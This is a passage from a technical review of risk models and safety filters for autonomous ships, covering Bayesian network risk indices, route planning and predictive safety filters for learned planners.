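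Utne and colleagues start their network with the hazard that the ship does not keep a safe distance from obstacles, then trace it back to its causes. They did this for one unsafe control action, a new trajectory that would bring an obstacle inside the ship's safety domain. Seven scenarios could lead to this action, including late detection, a wrong estimate of the ship's own position, and a turn too sharp for the hull. These scenarios depend on seventeen inputs, from traffic density to the reliability of the tracking software.

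Some scenarios add to the risk only by leading to other scenarios. For example, a ship that mistakes an iceberg for a cargo vessel may expect the iceberg to give way. The network therefore has an arrow from obstacle classification to the prediction of the obstacle's behavior, but no arrow directly from classification to the unsafe trajectory.

Utne and colleagues suggested states for every node but left the probability tables empty. The table for predicting an obstacle's intentions alone would need 8,748 rows, one for each combination of states of the eight nodes that feed into it. The network can't be validated without these probabilities, so the paper offers a systematic way to decide what belongs in a risk model but no evidence that the resulting model predicts anything.

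It also raises the problem of how much risk the ship should accept, which later work has not solved. The IMO's proposed criteria for new ships, which Utne and colleagues cite, limit a crew member's risk of death to 1 in 10,000 a year and a passenger's to 1 in 100,000. But a control system has to decide within seconds whether to make a particular turn, and Utne and colleagues call translating the yearly limits into such decisions "highly challenging".

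### Weighing risk against operating cost

According to Utne and colleagues, a controller can use a risk model either to react to the present level of risk or to simulate the ship some way ahead under different commands and pick the commands with the best predicted result. Either way, it needs to weigh risk against fuel and time, because a controller that minimized only collision risk would keep the ship in port.

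Johansen and Utne (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, built a controller that does this weighing. It combines a BBN derived from an STPA with the ship's control system and chooses which machinery to run, which control mode to use and what speed to aim for. A second engine burns fuel on every voyage but helps only when the first one fails, so running it may be worthwhile near a rocky shore but wasteful in open sea. In a case study, the controller adjusted all three settings as conditions changed along a route. In the doctoral thesis *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), Johansen argues that existing control systems optimise efficiency and cost very well but often have no means of assessing safety. Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, added a method for verifying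 such a controller.

The three settings don't include the route. In *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation*, Blindheim, Johansen and Utne (2023) added navigation to the decision. They turned STPA results into an optimisation problem that a model predictive controller solves as the ship sails, and tested this on a simulated coastal voyage.

A companion paper covers a danger that obstacle avoidance usually leaves out, that of a ship losing power and drifting ashore. Blindheim, Rokseth and Johansen (2023), in *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization*, define the risk of a possible future voyage $k$ as

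$$R_{G_k} = P(G_k)\, C_G$$

where $P(G_k)$ is the probability of grounding and $C_G$ the cost of one grounding. A ship grounds if it drifts ashore before the crew or the control system can restore power. Six hundred metres upwind of a reef and drifting at 1 metre per second, it has ten minutes. The model makes this comparison at regular intervals, for example every 30 seconds over the next hour, and adds up the probabilities, allowing for the fact that the ship can ground only once.

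The probability depends on the machinery as well as the route. A ship with two independent engines running loses power only if both stop, and it can recover by restarting either. Taking a route farther from the reef can reduce the risk as much as running a second engine. The planner looks for the cheapest combination of route and machinery with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. In a simulated coastal scenario, human assessors judged its paths to be more like a navigator's than those of selected earlier methods. Expressing risk as a cost makes it directly comparable with fuel, but requires someone to assign a monetary value to a grounding.

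### From seven measurements to one number

The planner by Gezer and colleagues runs a Bayesian belief network (BBN) at thousands of points on possible routes. At each point, the network estimates how likely and how severe a collision or grounding would be if the ship passed there on that heading at the predicted time. The planner uses no prices, and the network's inputs describe a move the ship might make rather than its present situation.

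The program first computes seven quantities and sorts each into a small number of states:

| Quantity | Range | States | Width of each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPA | 0–100 m | 5 | 20 m |
| TCPA | 0–120 s | 5 | 24 s |
| Relative speed | 0–5 m/s | 5 | 1 m/s |
| Distance to shore or nearest fixed obstacle | 0–150 m | 5 | 30 m |
| Depth | 0–200 m | 5 | 40 m |
| Traffic density | – | 2 | – |
| Land or shallow water ahead within 150 m | – | 2 | – |

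Values beyond a range go into its top state. Equal widths are simple but fit depth poorly. Water 7 metres deep gets the same label as water 39 metres deep, although only the shallower water is a concern for a ship that needs 6 metres. Distance to the nearest obstacle and the look-ahead test partly make up for this. The other ranges suit a small ship in a harbour. In the narrow-channel encounter described earlier, the short cut would pass the ferry at 130 metres, which this network would put in the state for the widest passing distances.

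The seven quantities feed nodes that rate the encounter, the waterway and the environment as negligible or critical. Those ratings feed recovery nodes, which represent the chance that the ship can still avoid an accident by means other than the planner. After these, each hazardous event has one node for the event itself and another for its severity, which also depends on nearby rescue resources.

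Gezer and colleagues use ranked nodes to avoid filling in huge tables by hand. A ranked node needs a weight for each factor that feeds into it and a variance for the uncertainty, and a formula generates the whole table from these values. The 8,748-row table in the network by Utne and colleagues would require only eight weights and a variance. This makes expert opinion easy to enter and adjust, but not more accurate.

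For each hazard $h$ at a point $x$, the risk model outputs a severity distribution, which gives the probability $p_{h,s}(x)$ of each severity level $s$. The negligible level covers no accident, or light contact without damage. A marginal accident causes cosmetic damage. A moderate accident damages the hull, propeller or rudder and causes minor injuries at most. A critical accident breaches the hull, causes serious injuries or spills a small amount of fuel, and the ship needs a tug. A catastrophic accident causes loss of life, loss of the ship or a large oil spill in the harbour.

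Each level has a weight: 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Dividing by 256 gives normalised weights $\tilde w_h(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the event index is the expected weight:

$$r_h(x) = \sum_s p_{h,s}(x)\,\tilde w_h(s)$$

The combined risk index merges the hazards:

$$r(x) = 1 - \prod_h \bigl(1 - r_h(x)\bigr)$$

Both measures stay between 0 and 1 and rise when an accident becomes more likely or more severe. The earlier planner by Kaya and colleagues added up accident probabilities along the path, so its total had no upper bound, and its cost function ignored severity.

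### The index worked by hand

In the narrow-channel example, the outdated chart shows 6.5 metres over the shoal, and the planner proposes to cross the shoal and pass ahead of the ferry. Suppose a network with ranges better suited to this ship produced the following probabilities at the worst point on the route. The probabilities are invented, but the weights come from Gezer and colleagues.

| Severity | Weight | Normalised weight | Grounding | Collision |
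|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 | 0 | 55% | 80% |
| Marginal | 4 | 0.0156 | 10% | 4% |
| Moderate | 16 | 0.0625 | 15% | 6% |
| Critical | 64 | 0.25 | 15% | 6% |
| Catastrophic | 256 | 1 | 5% | 4% |

The two event indices are

$$r_{\text{grounding}} = 0.0016 + 0.0094 + 0.0375 + 0.05 = 0.098$$

$$r_{\text{collision}} = 0.0006 + 0.0038 + 0.015 + 0.04 = 0.059$$

and together they give

$$r = 1 - (1 - 0.098)(1 - 0.059) = 0.152 \text{ (before rounding the event indices)}$$

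The limit in the harbour study is 0.15, so the planner rejects this point, although either hazard alone would have passed. A risk model is supposed to catch routes like this, which break no single rule. But the point only narrowly exceeds the limit. If the chance of a catastrophic collision were 3% instead of 4%, with the other percentage point moved to negligible, the index would be 0.143 and the ship would cross the shoal.

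### How the search uses the index

The planner uses RRT*, a sampling search that refines the rapidly-exploring random tree, and has no trained component. The search picks a random point in navigable water and extends the tree up to 50 metres towards it, adding a new point where the extension ends. It connects the new point to whichever existing point within 150 metres gives the best-scoring route from the start. Then it reconnects any neighbouring points that would have a better-scoring route through the new one.

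The cost of a straight segment, or edge, is

$$c = \alpha\,\ell + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\,\rho + \gamma\,\tau$$

Here $\ell$ is its length in metres, $\rho$ is its average risk index multiplied by its length, and $\tau$ is a penalty for changing heading. With the study's settings ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 100$, $\gamma = 0.6$), a metre of risk-free water adds 0.1 to the total, and a metre with index $r$ adds a further $90r$. An index of 0.0011 therefore doubles the amount a metre adds. A 45-degree turn, the sharpest the planner allows, adds as much as 75 metres of extra distance.

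A separate test rejects any edge on which the highest index exceeds 0.15. An edge with indices of 0.02 and 0.20 at its two sample points averages only 0.11, but the planner still rejects it. Kaya and colleagues put 70% of the weight on risk and found an average hazard probability of 4% over 50 runs, but the worst path reached 50%, which shows that a cost alone is not enough.

The test has two gaps. First, the search takes at most three samples per edge, so on a 150-metre edge they are 50 metres apart, and a danger narrower than that can fall between them. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can underestimate the peak risk. Second, the published algorithm stops only once it has both used up its budget of points and reached the goal. If every route breaks the limit, the search continues until another component stops it, so the ship needs a timer outside the planner.

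*Risk-informed control systems for improved operational performance and decision-making* identifies four uses for a risk model in a control system. It can make decisions directly, provide an input to an optimiser, constrain the optimiser, or inform a map. Gezer and colleagues combine the last three. Their planner keeps the network's full output for every point in the tree, including rejected points, and can turn these outputs into a map. The map can show, for instance, that the risk comes from grounding on one side of a channel and from collision on the other. A remote operator could use this to understand why the ship took a longer route. Each value also depends on the ship's heading and time of arrival, so the map isn't quite a chart of dangerous places.

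### What the limit lets through

Suppose the network estimates a 14% chance of catastrophe at one point on the route, and the other outcomes add almost nothing to the risk index. The index is then 0.14 × 1 = 0.14, which is below 0.15, so the point passes. If the 14% is a literal probability, the planner would accept a passage that ends in death, the loss of the ship or a large oil spill about one time in seven.

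A route can pass even when milder accidents are certain. If the ship were sure to both collide and run aground, with moderate damage from each, the index would be $1 - (1 - 0.0625)^2 = 0.12$.

Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate the network to accident data, and they say that its values are for comparing situations and are not accident frequencies. That is reasonable for a research planner, but it means that 0.15 is a cut-off on an unvalidated scale, not a 15% risk of any outcome. A point that scores 0.14 might have a true chance of catastrophe of one in seven or one in a million, and the paper gives no way to tell which.

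Anyone who calibrates the network must also choose a new limit. If the network's probabilities matched real accident rates, the probability of catastrophe at a fairly dangerous point might be 0.00001. Almost every point would then score far below the current limit of 0.15, and no point would be rejected. Choosing a new limit raises the same translation problem that Utne and colleagues described.

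In practice the cost function protects the ship more than the limit does. It scores fifty metres at an index of 0.14 the same as 6.35 kilometres of risk-free water, so the search would select almost any detour it found. The limit matters when the tree contains no better route, which is most likely in a narrow entrance with traffic.

Calibrating a risk model on accidents alone would take too long. A fleet would need about 300,000 passages without a catastrophe to confirm with 95% confidence that catastrophes happen on fewer than 1 in 100,000 passages. Events earlier in the chain leading to an accident are easier to count. Utne and colleagues point to the oil and gas industry, which tracks the loss of main safety functions because these failures precede accidents and involve less uncertainty. The equivalent on a ship might be late detections or failures of the collision avoidance system. *Towards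 an online risk model for autonomous marine systems (AMS)* (2022) proposes criteria for judging whether an online risk model is valid and effective, using an underwater vehicle under ice as its example.

### Run times in the Kristiansund study

Gezer and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation of the western entrance to Kristiansund, a Norwegian harbour, where a narrow passage has shallow water on both sides. The simulated ship has the dimensions of NTNU's 36-metre research vessel *Gunnerus* and moves at a constant 3 metres per second. The planner excludes all water shallower than 6 metres. While the ship follows one plan, the planner searches for the next using a new snapshot of the traffic. The route shifted over three successive plans as another vessel moved through the area.

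The search spends nearly all its time on the BBN, so its run time is roughly the number of risk calculations multiplied by the time each one takes, $t_r$. Every new point has to be compared with its neighbours, and the number of neighbours grows with the tree. The total number of calculations therefore grows with the square of the number of points $N$:

$$Q \approx \kappa\,\bar n\,\frac{\pi \ell_{\text{nb}}^2}{A}\,N^2$$

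In this formula $\ell_{\text{nb}}$ is the 150-metre neighbourhood radius, $A$ the navigable area, $\bar n$ the average number of samples per edge, and $\kappa$ the share of candidate edges that reach the risk model at all. If a new plan must be ready within $T_{\max}$ seconds, the largest search that fits is

$$N_{\max} \le \sqrt{\frac{T_{\max}\,A}{\kappa\,\bar n\,\pi\,\ell_{\text{nb}}^2\,t_r}}$$

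Each calculation took 0.19 milliseconds, almost regardless of the size of the tree, so about 88,000 calculations fit within the 16.7-second deadline. The measured count reached that number when the tree had about 1,640 points, so the study's standard setting of 1,500 points meets the deadline. The tree had about a fifth fewer neighbours per point than the formula predicts, because land cuts off part of the search circle near the shore, so the formula gives a conservative estimate of the computing time.

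The number of points the search can cover falls with the square root of the risk model's run time, so a more detailed model that runs ten times slower would cut the search to about 520 points. Doubling the ship's speed instead would halve the deadline and cut the search to about 1,160 points. No general formula gives the run time of a BBN from its structure, so designers have to measure $t_r$ on the ship's own computer.

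These measurements show that the planner is fast enough for a small ship moving slowly, but not whether its routes prevent accidents. The study did not simulate the ship's dynamics or compare accident rates with those of a planner that ignores risk.

### Expert tables, independent hazards and steady target ships

Gezer and colleagues set the weights and variances in the network themselves. They suggest replacing these values with the results of a structured study, such as the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts revises its estimates over several rounds. They add that any network meeting a short list of requirements can replace theirs without changes to the planner. This is true of the software, but the limit and the cost weights would need new values. Another weakness is that the BBN doesn't measure the uncertainty in its own tables, so a probability of 5% looks the same whether it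 comes from decades of records or from a guess.

The combination rule also multiplies as if collision and grounding were independent, although fog or a narrow channel makes both more likely. This matters less. If two hazards each had an index of 0.10 and always occurred together, the rule would give 0.19 where 0.10 might be fairer, so it errs towards caution. If they never occurred together, 0.19 would be only slightly below the correct 0.20. The rule does miss accidents that make another one worse, such as a collision that disables the rudder just upwind of a reef.

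The assumption that target ships hold their course and speed is more serious. The planner compensates by searching repeatedly from current positions. But a search can take 16.7 seconds, and in that time a ferry at 5 metres per second covers 83 metres, most of the network's range for DCPA. The network by Utne and colleagues had a node for uncertainty about how an obstacle will move, based on its type, its signals and the traffic around it. None of the seven quantities in the harbour study accounts for this uncertainty. Adding such a node would raise the index near vessels that are hard to predict, such as a fishing boat at work, without requiring a better forecast of where they will go.

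Gezer and colleagues also propose adding the COLREGs to the network, because a manoeuvre that other ships do not expect adds risk even when it leaves plenty of room. This would penalise breaking the rules, but a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh the penalty.

### Which measure of risk to use

An expected value discards the shape of the distribution, so a 14% chance of catastrophe and a 56% chance of a critical accident both have an index of 0.14. A harbour master would be unlikely to treat them as equal. Gezer and colleagues describe their weights as a simplification and name several alternatives. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) surveys one family of these, tail risk measures, which focus on the worst outcomes.

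One of these is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. At a share of 10%, the CVaR of the possible catastrophe is 1, because the worst tenth of cases are all catastrophic. The CVaR of the possible critical accident is 0.25. A limit on CVaR would therefore distinguish the two, but somebody would have to choose the share, and the result would be no more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate it.

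*Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* (Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues, 2025) compared three risk metrics for a surface vehicle that follows an underwater one: expected economic loss, individual risk and the probability of a hazardous event. In simulations and in trials with a real vehicle in the Trondheimsfjord, each metric influenced the planned path differently. This could be because they measure different things. Event probability does not distinguish a scratched hull from a sinking. Economic loss gives little weight to a kayak because it is cheap, while individual risk gives it a lot because it measures danger to a person. For an uncrewed vehicle alone among rocks, economic loss gives more weight to a collision than individual risk does.

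Designers also choose how to give the planner risk information, and Gezer and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Kristensen, Skjetne and Utne of several ways to supply the same estimates. Utne (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, argues that a metric for this purpose must combine place and time, cover both immediate and long-term risk, account for uncertainty, and make sense to a human supervisor. The index by Gezer and colleagues meets some of these requirements, since it varies with place and arrival time and the operator can break it down by hazard, but it includes no measure of its own uncertainty.

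For a ship with people on board or nearby, a single metric is probably the wrong goal. Gezer and colleagues allow separate severity nodes for people, the environment and the vessel, each with its own weights, but then merge them into one number. A separate limit on harm to people would prevent a reduction in hull damage from offsetting that harm.

### Scoring a learned planner's route

The risk model can judge a route regardless of how the planner found it. The network needs a position, a heading and an arrival time, which any route with a speed attached provides. A checking program would sample the learned planner's smoothed track every 25 metres, or a simulated track if the planner outputs only headings or thruster commands. At each point, it would move the target ships to their predicted positions, run the network and compute the risk index. If the index exceeded the limit at any point,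 the program would reject the route and report where the index peaked and which hazard caused the peak.

*Evaluation Simulator Platform for Extended Collision Risk of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* describes a method that rates paths from different navigation algorithms on static, dynamic and historic risk factors. It combines the factors using fuzzy logic, which applies expert rules to loose categories such as "near" and "far". It then takes the root mean square over the path to get a single score, which gives high values more weight than a plain average would. The method compares finished paths to find the one with the lowest risk.

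A risk model gives less protection when it only checks a planned route than when it guides the search for one. In the planner by Gezer and colleagues, the cost function steers the ship away from a point with an index of 0.14 whenever the search finds a better route. A check that only accepts or rejects routes compares the index with a limit, so it would approve that point even if a safe detour were available.

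Designers could restore the comparison by scoring several routes at once: a few from the learned policy, one from a conventional planner, and one that keeps to the channel at reduced speed. The ship would take the learned planner's preferred route only if it was under the limit and scored no worse than the best alternative. This suits an uncalibrated index, because Gezer and colleagues claim that the index can be used to rank options. Scoring five 1-kilometre routes would take about 40 milliseconds, though the conventional planner would need to start its search earlier.

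The network would also need to handle changes of speed. Gezer and colleagues assume a constant 3 metres per second, while a learned planner may slow down or speed up to avoid traffic. The checking program can easily adjust the arrival times. However, a grounding at 10 knots does more damage than one at 3 knots, and the network cannot account for this because the ship's own speed is not among its seven inputs.

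Larsen and colleagues trained their policy on a collision risk index. A designer who wants to use risk in both training and checking should use a different risk model for each, built by different people from different evidence. If both use the same index, training pushes the policy towards routes with a low index, including those where the index is low by mistake, such as a track through 7 metres of water that has the same depth label as 39 metres. The check would approve those routes because it contains the same mistake.

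## How does a safety filter correct a dangerous command?

A risk model can reject a route that looks dangerous over the next few minutes, but the ship still needs a thrust and rudder command for the next half second. A safety filter checks whether the ship could still stay safe after carrying out the learned planner's command for that interval. If so, the filter sends the command to the actuators unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the closest one that passes the check.

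The predictive safety filter (PSF) makes this check by simulating the ship's future motion. Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced the method in 2021 for learned controllers in general. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023) adapted it to ships in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, and their simulations are probably still the most detailed test of it on a marine planner.

### The problem the filter solves

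At every time step the filter looks for a sequence of commands $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_L \rVert_W^2$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
x_0 &= x(t) && \text{(start from the ship's present state)}\\
x_{i+1} &= f(x_i, u_i) && \text{(move as the ship model predicts)}\\
u_{\min} \le u_i &\le u_{\max} && \text{(respect the actuator limits)}\\
d(p_i, O_i) &\ge d_{\text{safe}} && \text{(keep clear of every obstacle)}\\
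x_N &\in X_f && \text{(end in the terminal safe set)}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $u_L$ is the learned planner's command, which in this design is a forward thrust and a turning moment. The state $x$ contains the ship's position $p$, heading and velocities, and $O_i$ is the area that obstacles will cover at step $i$. The prediction covers 25 seconds in 50 half-second steps. Vaaler and colleagues also limit the ship's velocities.

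The quantity that the filter minimises depends only on the first command, $u_0$. The filter computes the other 49 to check that a safe continuation exists. The ship carries out $u_0$, and the filter solves the whole problem again from the new state. If the planner's command, $u_L$, already allows a safe continuation, the best solution is $u_0 = u_L$, and the filter leaves the command unchanged. Conventional MPC planners use the same method to follow a reference path, but the filter does not steer towards a destination.

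The weights $W$ define what counts as a small change. Vaaler and colleagues scaled each command by its range and penalized changes in thrust a hundred times as heavily as changes in turning moment. Changing the turning moment across its whole range is therefore penalized no more than changing the thrust by a tenth of its range, so the filter tends to steer around an obstacle instead of slowing down.

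For fixed obstacles, the filter takes the five nearest lidar detections in each of 20 sectors around the ship, draws a circle of 8 metres around each detection, and adds a 5-metre margin. For each target ship, it draws a circle with a radius equal to that ship's length, adds the same margin, and moves the circle at the target's current velocity. A dedicated solver solved the resulting optimisation problem in under 10 milliseconds on average, so solving one at every step need not be slow.

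Because the filter makes the smallest possible change to the current command, it does not intervene until the last step at which a safe way out remains. Vaaler and colleagues' plots show corrections only when the ship is already very close to an obstacle. This gives the planner as much freedom as possible, but an officer on another ship would see the vessel hold a bad course and then swerve, which is hard to reconcile with the early action that the COLREGs require.

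### How a terminal set extends a 25-second prediction

A path that is clear for the next 25 seconds is not safe if it leaves the ship too close to a rock to avoid it. In the narrow-channel encounter described earlier, the proposed route reaches the shoal after 50 seconds, or 250 metres at 5 metres per second. If we ignore turning for simplicity and assume the ship can slow by 0.05 metres per second each second, it needs 100 seconds and exactly 250 metres to stop.

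A filter that checked only the next 25 seconds would approve full speed until the ship was 125 metres from the shoal. Even with full braking from there, the ship would run aground at 3.5 metres per second. The filter must therefore also check that the ship can stay safe after the last predicted state. If the ship starts braking at 250 metres, after 25 seconds it is moving at 3.75 metres per second and has 141 metres left, which is just enough to stop. With this check, the filter would order braking at 250 metres, because a ship that braked any later could not stop before the shoal.

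The terminal safe set $X_f$ expresses this condition. It is a control invariant set, which means that from every state in the set, some permitted command leads to another state in the set. Once inside, the ship can stay inside forever. Vaaler and colleagues define theirs with two requirements on the final position $p_N$ and velocity $\nu_N$:

$$d(p_N, O_N) \ge d_{\text{safe}} + d_f, \qquad \nu_N^{T} P\, \nu_N \le 1$$

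The second requirement limits the forward, sideways and turning velocities together. The designers compute the matrix $P$ and a backup control law in advance, so that a ship within this limit can use the backup law to stay within a distance $d_f$ of $p_N$ from then on. The first requirement puts $p_N$ at least $d_{\text{safe}} + d_f$ from every obstacle. The ship can use up at most $d_f$ of that distance, so at any later time $t$

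$$d(p_t, O_N) \ge (d_{\text{safe}} + d_f) - d_f = d_{\text{safe}}$$

In the braking example, $d_f$ would be 141 metres.

The ship normally doesn't use the backup law. At the next time step, the filter already has a valid solution, which is the rest of the old plan with one step of the backup law added at the end. It can improve on this solution if the planner's new command allows. So once the problem has a solution, it always has one, and the ship stays safe as long as the filter keeps running.

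This reasoning holds only if the ship model is exact, including the effects of wind and current. The filter must have data on every obstacle and predict its movement correctly for 25 seconds, after which the obstacle must stay where it is. The backup law must work on the real ship, and the solver must find a solution in time at every step. None of these conditions holds exactly at sea, or even in the simulations that Vaaler and colleagues ran.

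### Results on a simulated model ship

The simulated vessel was CyberShip II, a 1:70 replica of a supply ship. Vaaler and colleagues trained one planner with the filter and a baseline planner without it. They trained both using PPO and a reward based on the one by Meyer and colleagues. The filtered planner also received a penalty whenever the filter changed its command.

The first set of scenarios had eight stationary obstacles along a 500-metre path. The second had five stationary and five moving obstacles. The third added random forces and a current of up to about 20% of the ship's top speed. After a million time steps of training, each planner ran 100 new episodes per set. The baseline planner avoided collisions in 98%, 96% and 95% of episodes in the three sets, and the filtered planner avoided them in every episode. With 100 episodes per set, differences of two to five collisions may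 partly be due to chance.

The difference during training was much larger. In the first set, the baseline planner crashed in about 40% of its episodes over the first 200,000 time steps, while the filtered planner never crashed. Because a crash ends the episode, avoiding crashes let the filtered planner meet several dangerous situations in one episode and learn from each. It also seemed to find a good route after less training. For a planner that trains on a real boat, where crashes do real damage, avoiding them would be the main benefit.

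Vaaler and colleagues then trained the planners for two million steps and tested them in three scenarios built from Norwegian terrain data and recorded ship traffic. The filtered planner collided three times in 300 episodes, once at Agdenes, a narrow fjord entrance with two-way traffic, and twice at Sørbuøya, among hundreds of small islands. The baseline planner collided more often in both places. In the Trondheim scenario, where the ship crosses a fjord through traffic, the filter reduced the collision rate from 17% to zero.

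The filter received the position, shape and velocity of every target ship, while the baseline planner had no information about velocities. Vaaler and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair, but it may matter more than they suggest. When they gave the filter only lidar readings, it no longer prevented every collision with moving obstacles during training, so some of the improvement came from better information. Testing a baseline planner that also received the velocities would show how much, but they left that for future work because it would make training harder.

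### Where the guarantee breaks down

The published constraints are strict, but for the program used in the tests, Vaaler and colleagues softened the limits on the ship's state and its distance from obstacles so that the solver would always return an answer. A soft constraint allows violations, but measures them with a slack variable and penalises them. This is sensible, because a filter that returns its best attempt in an emergency is better than one that returns no command. But it means the filter no longer guarantees a distance of 5 metres and only heavily penalises smaller distances. The penalty has to be large enough that the filter never accepts a violation just to stay closer to the planner's command. The crew or supervisor should also receive an alert whenever the slack is above zero, because the proof no longer applies.

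The proof that the terminal set works also covers only a simplified ship. To compute $P$ and the backup law, Vaaler and colleagues dropped the nonlinear part of the water's resistance and approximated the remaining equations with linear ones that are accurate near one operating condition, full speed ahead. They note that the missing resistance mostly helps to slow the ship, but that this isn't true for turning, so the set may need to be smaller. They recommend checking it against the full equations and adjusting it until it passes. Full speed is an odd choice for a claim about staying near one point, because a ship at that speed doesn't stay near any point. The linear equations seem to describe deviations from steady forward motion instead of distance from a fixed position.

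The filter's most serious gap is probably its assumption that each target ship will hold its course and speed for 25 seconds. In the Agdenes collision, a target ship was going to cross safely ahead, but then turned to starboard towards the own ship. By then the ships were too close for the own ship to avoid a collision with the thrust available. The target ship was replaying a recorded track and could not react, so a real crew might have prevented the collision. The filter could not have prevented it with any settings unless it had allowed for the turn in advance.

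The claim about what happens after the horizon does not cover moving ships, even if they behave as predicted. The last formula above measures distance from $O_N$, the obstacles' positions at the end of the horizon, so beyond that time it only accounts for obstacles that stay in place, such as rocks. A ship that stops in the middle of a shipping lane can satisfy the terminal condition and still be in the way of a ferry a minute later. In the narrow-channel example, the two ships come closest after 130 seconds, so a 25-second filter would not take the encounter into account until it was well under way.

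A full-size ship would also need a longer horizon. For hulls of the same shape, response time grows with the square root of length, so a ship 70 times as long as the model takes about 8.4 times as long to make the same manoeuvre. The 25-second horizon would become three and a half minutes. The assumption of constant speed and course, which already failed once over 25 seconds, would have to hold throughout.

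Among the islands at Sørbuøya, the ship sometimes avoided a collision but never reached its goal. The filter keeps the ship 13 metres from every detected point on a fixed obstacle, so it blocks any gap narrower than 26 metres, and the terminal buffer $d_f$ may block wider ones. If the gaps ahead and on both sides are closed, the ship can only get out by turning back. The filter does not search for such a route, because it only minimises the change to the present command. The planner had also rarely encountered this situation in training. In one Trondheim episode, the planner apparently tried to take the ship ahead of a crossing vessel but could not. The ship ended up sailing alongside that vessel and strayed several hundred metres from its own path.

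Smaller margins would open more gaps but leave less room for error. It would be better to keep the margins as they are and give the ship a conventional planner that can use a map to find the way back out.

### The digital twin study

Vaaler and colleagues gave the filter perfect information about target ships. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (Menges, von Brandis and Rasheed, 2024) partly relaxes this assumption. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical system that receives data from the real world. The one in this paper reproduces the Trondheim fjord in a game engine, with live weather and ship positions, and runs the same kind of filter.

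Its tracker locates target ships using AIS reports, which arrive only about once a minute, and simulated lidar, which fills the gaps between them. It fits an ellipse to the lidar points from each hull, then uses a Kalman filter to combine both sources and predict the vessel's path, with an uncertainty that grows over time. The ellipse fit still worked on lidar points with added noise.

The predictions were fairly accurate in open water but sometimes became unstable near the coast. Menges and colleagues suspect that the game engine or the assumption of constant velocity caused the instability. A filter that relies on these tracks would lose accuracy in the waters where there is the least room for error. Menges and colleagues report that the filter lowered collision rates during training, and that the rate fell to zero only when the filter had information on how the obstacles were moving, but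 they refer readers to the 2023 study for a detailed analysis. The twin was not connected to a real vessel, so its results come only from simulation.

### Planners that come to depend on their filter

A filter that prevents every collision in training also removes the main signal that teaches the planner to avoid them. The reward includes a large penalty for collisions, but the planner never receives it because no collisions occur. Without another warning signal, the planner can learn to head straight for the goal and rely on the filter to avoid collisions.

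Vaaler and colleagues tested for this by training four planners with the filter on, then switching it off for 100 episodes with stationary obstacles.

| Penalties during training | Episodes without a collision, filter off |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| For being corrected by the filter | 94% |
| For closeness to obstacles | 99% |
| Both | 99% |

The planner trained with no penalties depended almost completely on the filter, though it might have looked as safe as the others while the filter was on. A penalty for being corrected taught most of the missing skill, because each correction marked a mistake. A direct penalty for closeness worked slightly better, and adding the correction penalty to it made no measurable difference. For comparison, the baseline planner, which never had a filter, avoided collisions in 98% of its episodes with stationary obstacles. Training with a filter therefore doesn't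 have to make a planner dependent on it, as long as the reward penalises dangerous behaviour as well as actual damage.

The test did not include moving ships. The planner is likely to depend on the filter more around them, because it lacks the velocities that the filter has and so cannot fully learn to make the filter's corrections itself.

In the safety argument, a filter and a planner count as two safeguards only if each would often succeed alone. With the planner that was not trained on dangerous situations, the system has only one safeguard, the filter. If the filter's solver fails or the ship's tracks drop out, the chance of a collision on such a course is 77%. Designers should therefore report results with the filter off as well as on, and record how often it intervenes. A rising number of corrections during a voyage is also an early sign that the planner is meeting situations it cannot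 handle well, and a supervisor can use it to decide when to switch to a fallback controller.

Gonzalez and colleagues had a related problem with the hand-written traffic rules in their swimmer rescue system. When the rules were active during training, they changed the networks' commands, so networks that behaved differently produced similar tracks. This made it hard to distinguish good networks from bad ones during training. For one set of simulated tests, the team switched the rules off during training and restored them afterwards.

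Zhang and colleagues likewise trained their policy without its filter and added the filter only after training. Such a policy can't learn to rely on the filter. But it was never corrected in training, so a correction may put the ship in a position that the policy never reached there.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) is a cheaper kind of filter that doesn't simulate the future. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the ship's state that is positive when the ship is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then allows only commands for which

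$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from danger, $h$ is large and the ship may approach quickly. As $h$ shrinks, so does the permitted rate of approach, and at $h = 0$ the ship may not get any closer. In the usual design, each vessel or obstacle adds one linear inequality on the thrust and rudder, and finding the nearest command that satisfies them all is a small problem that a computer solves very quickly. Thyri and colleagues built a collision avoidance module for surface vessels on this principle in 2020.

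*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual forecast of other vessels' movements with a worst case. The filter assumes that each nearby vessel will use its thrust and rudder in whatever way brings it closer fastest. It sets $\alpha$ to 1 per second and uses $h = d^2 - r^2$, where $d$ is the distance between two craft and $r$ is a safety radius of 15 metres.

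Suppose two craft approach head-on and the other one can do at most 2 metres per second. Ignoring the turning terms in the full method, the own ship's speed must satisfy

$$v \le \frac{d^2 - 15^2}{2d} - 2$$

At 25 metres the limit is 6 metres per second, which is no restriction for these craft. At 19.5 metres it falls to 2 metres per second, and at 17.1 metres the own ship must stop. At 15 metres it has to back away at 2 metres per second. This is why Paine and colleagues explicitly assume that the own ship can move at least as fast as any vessel near it. A small robot boat can often do that, but a loaded tanker near a speedboat can't.

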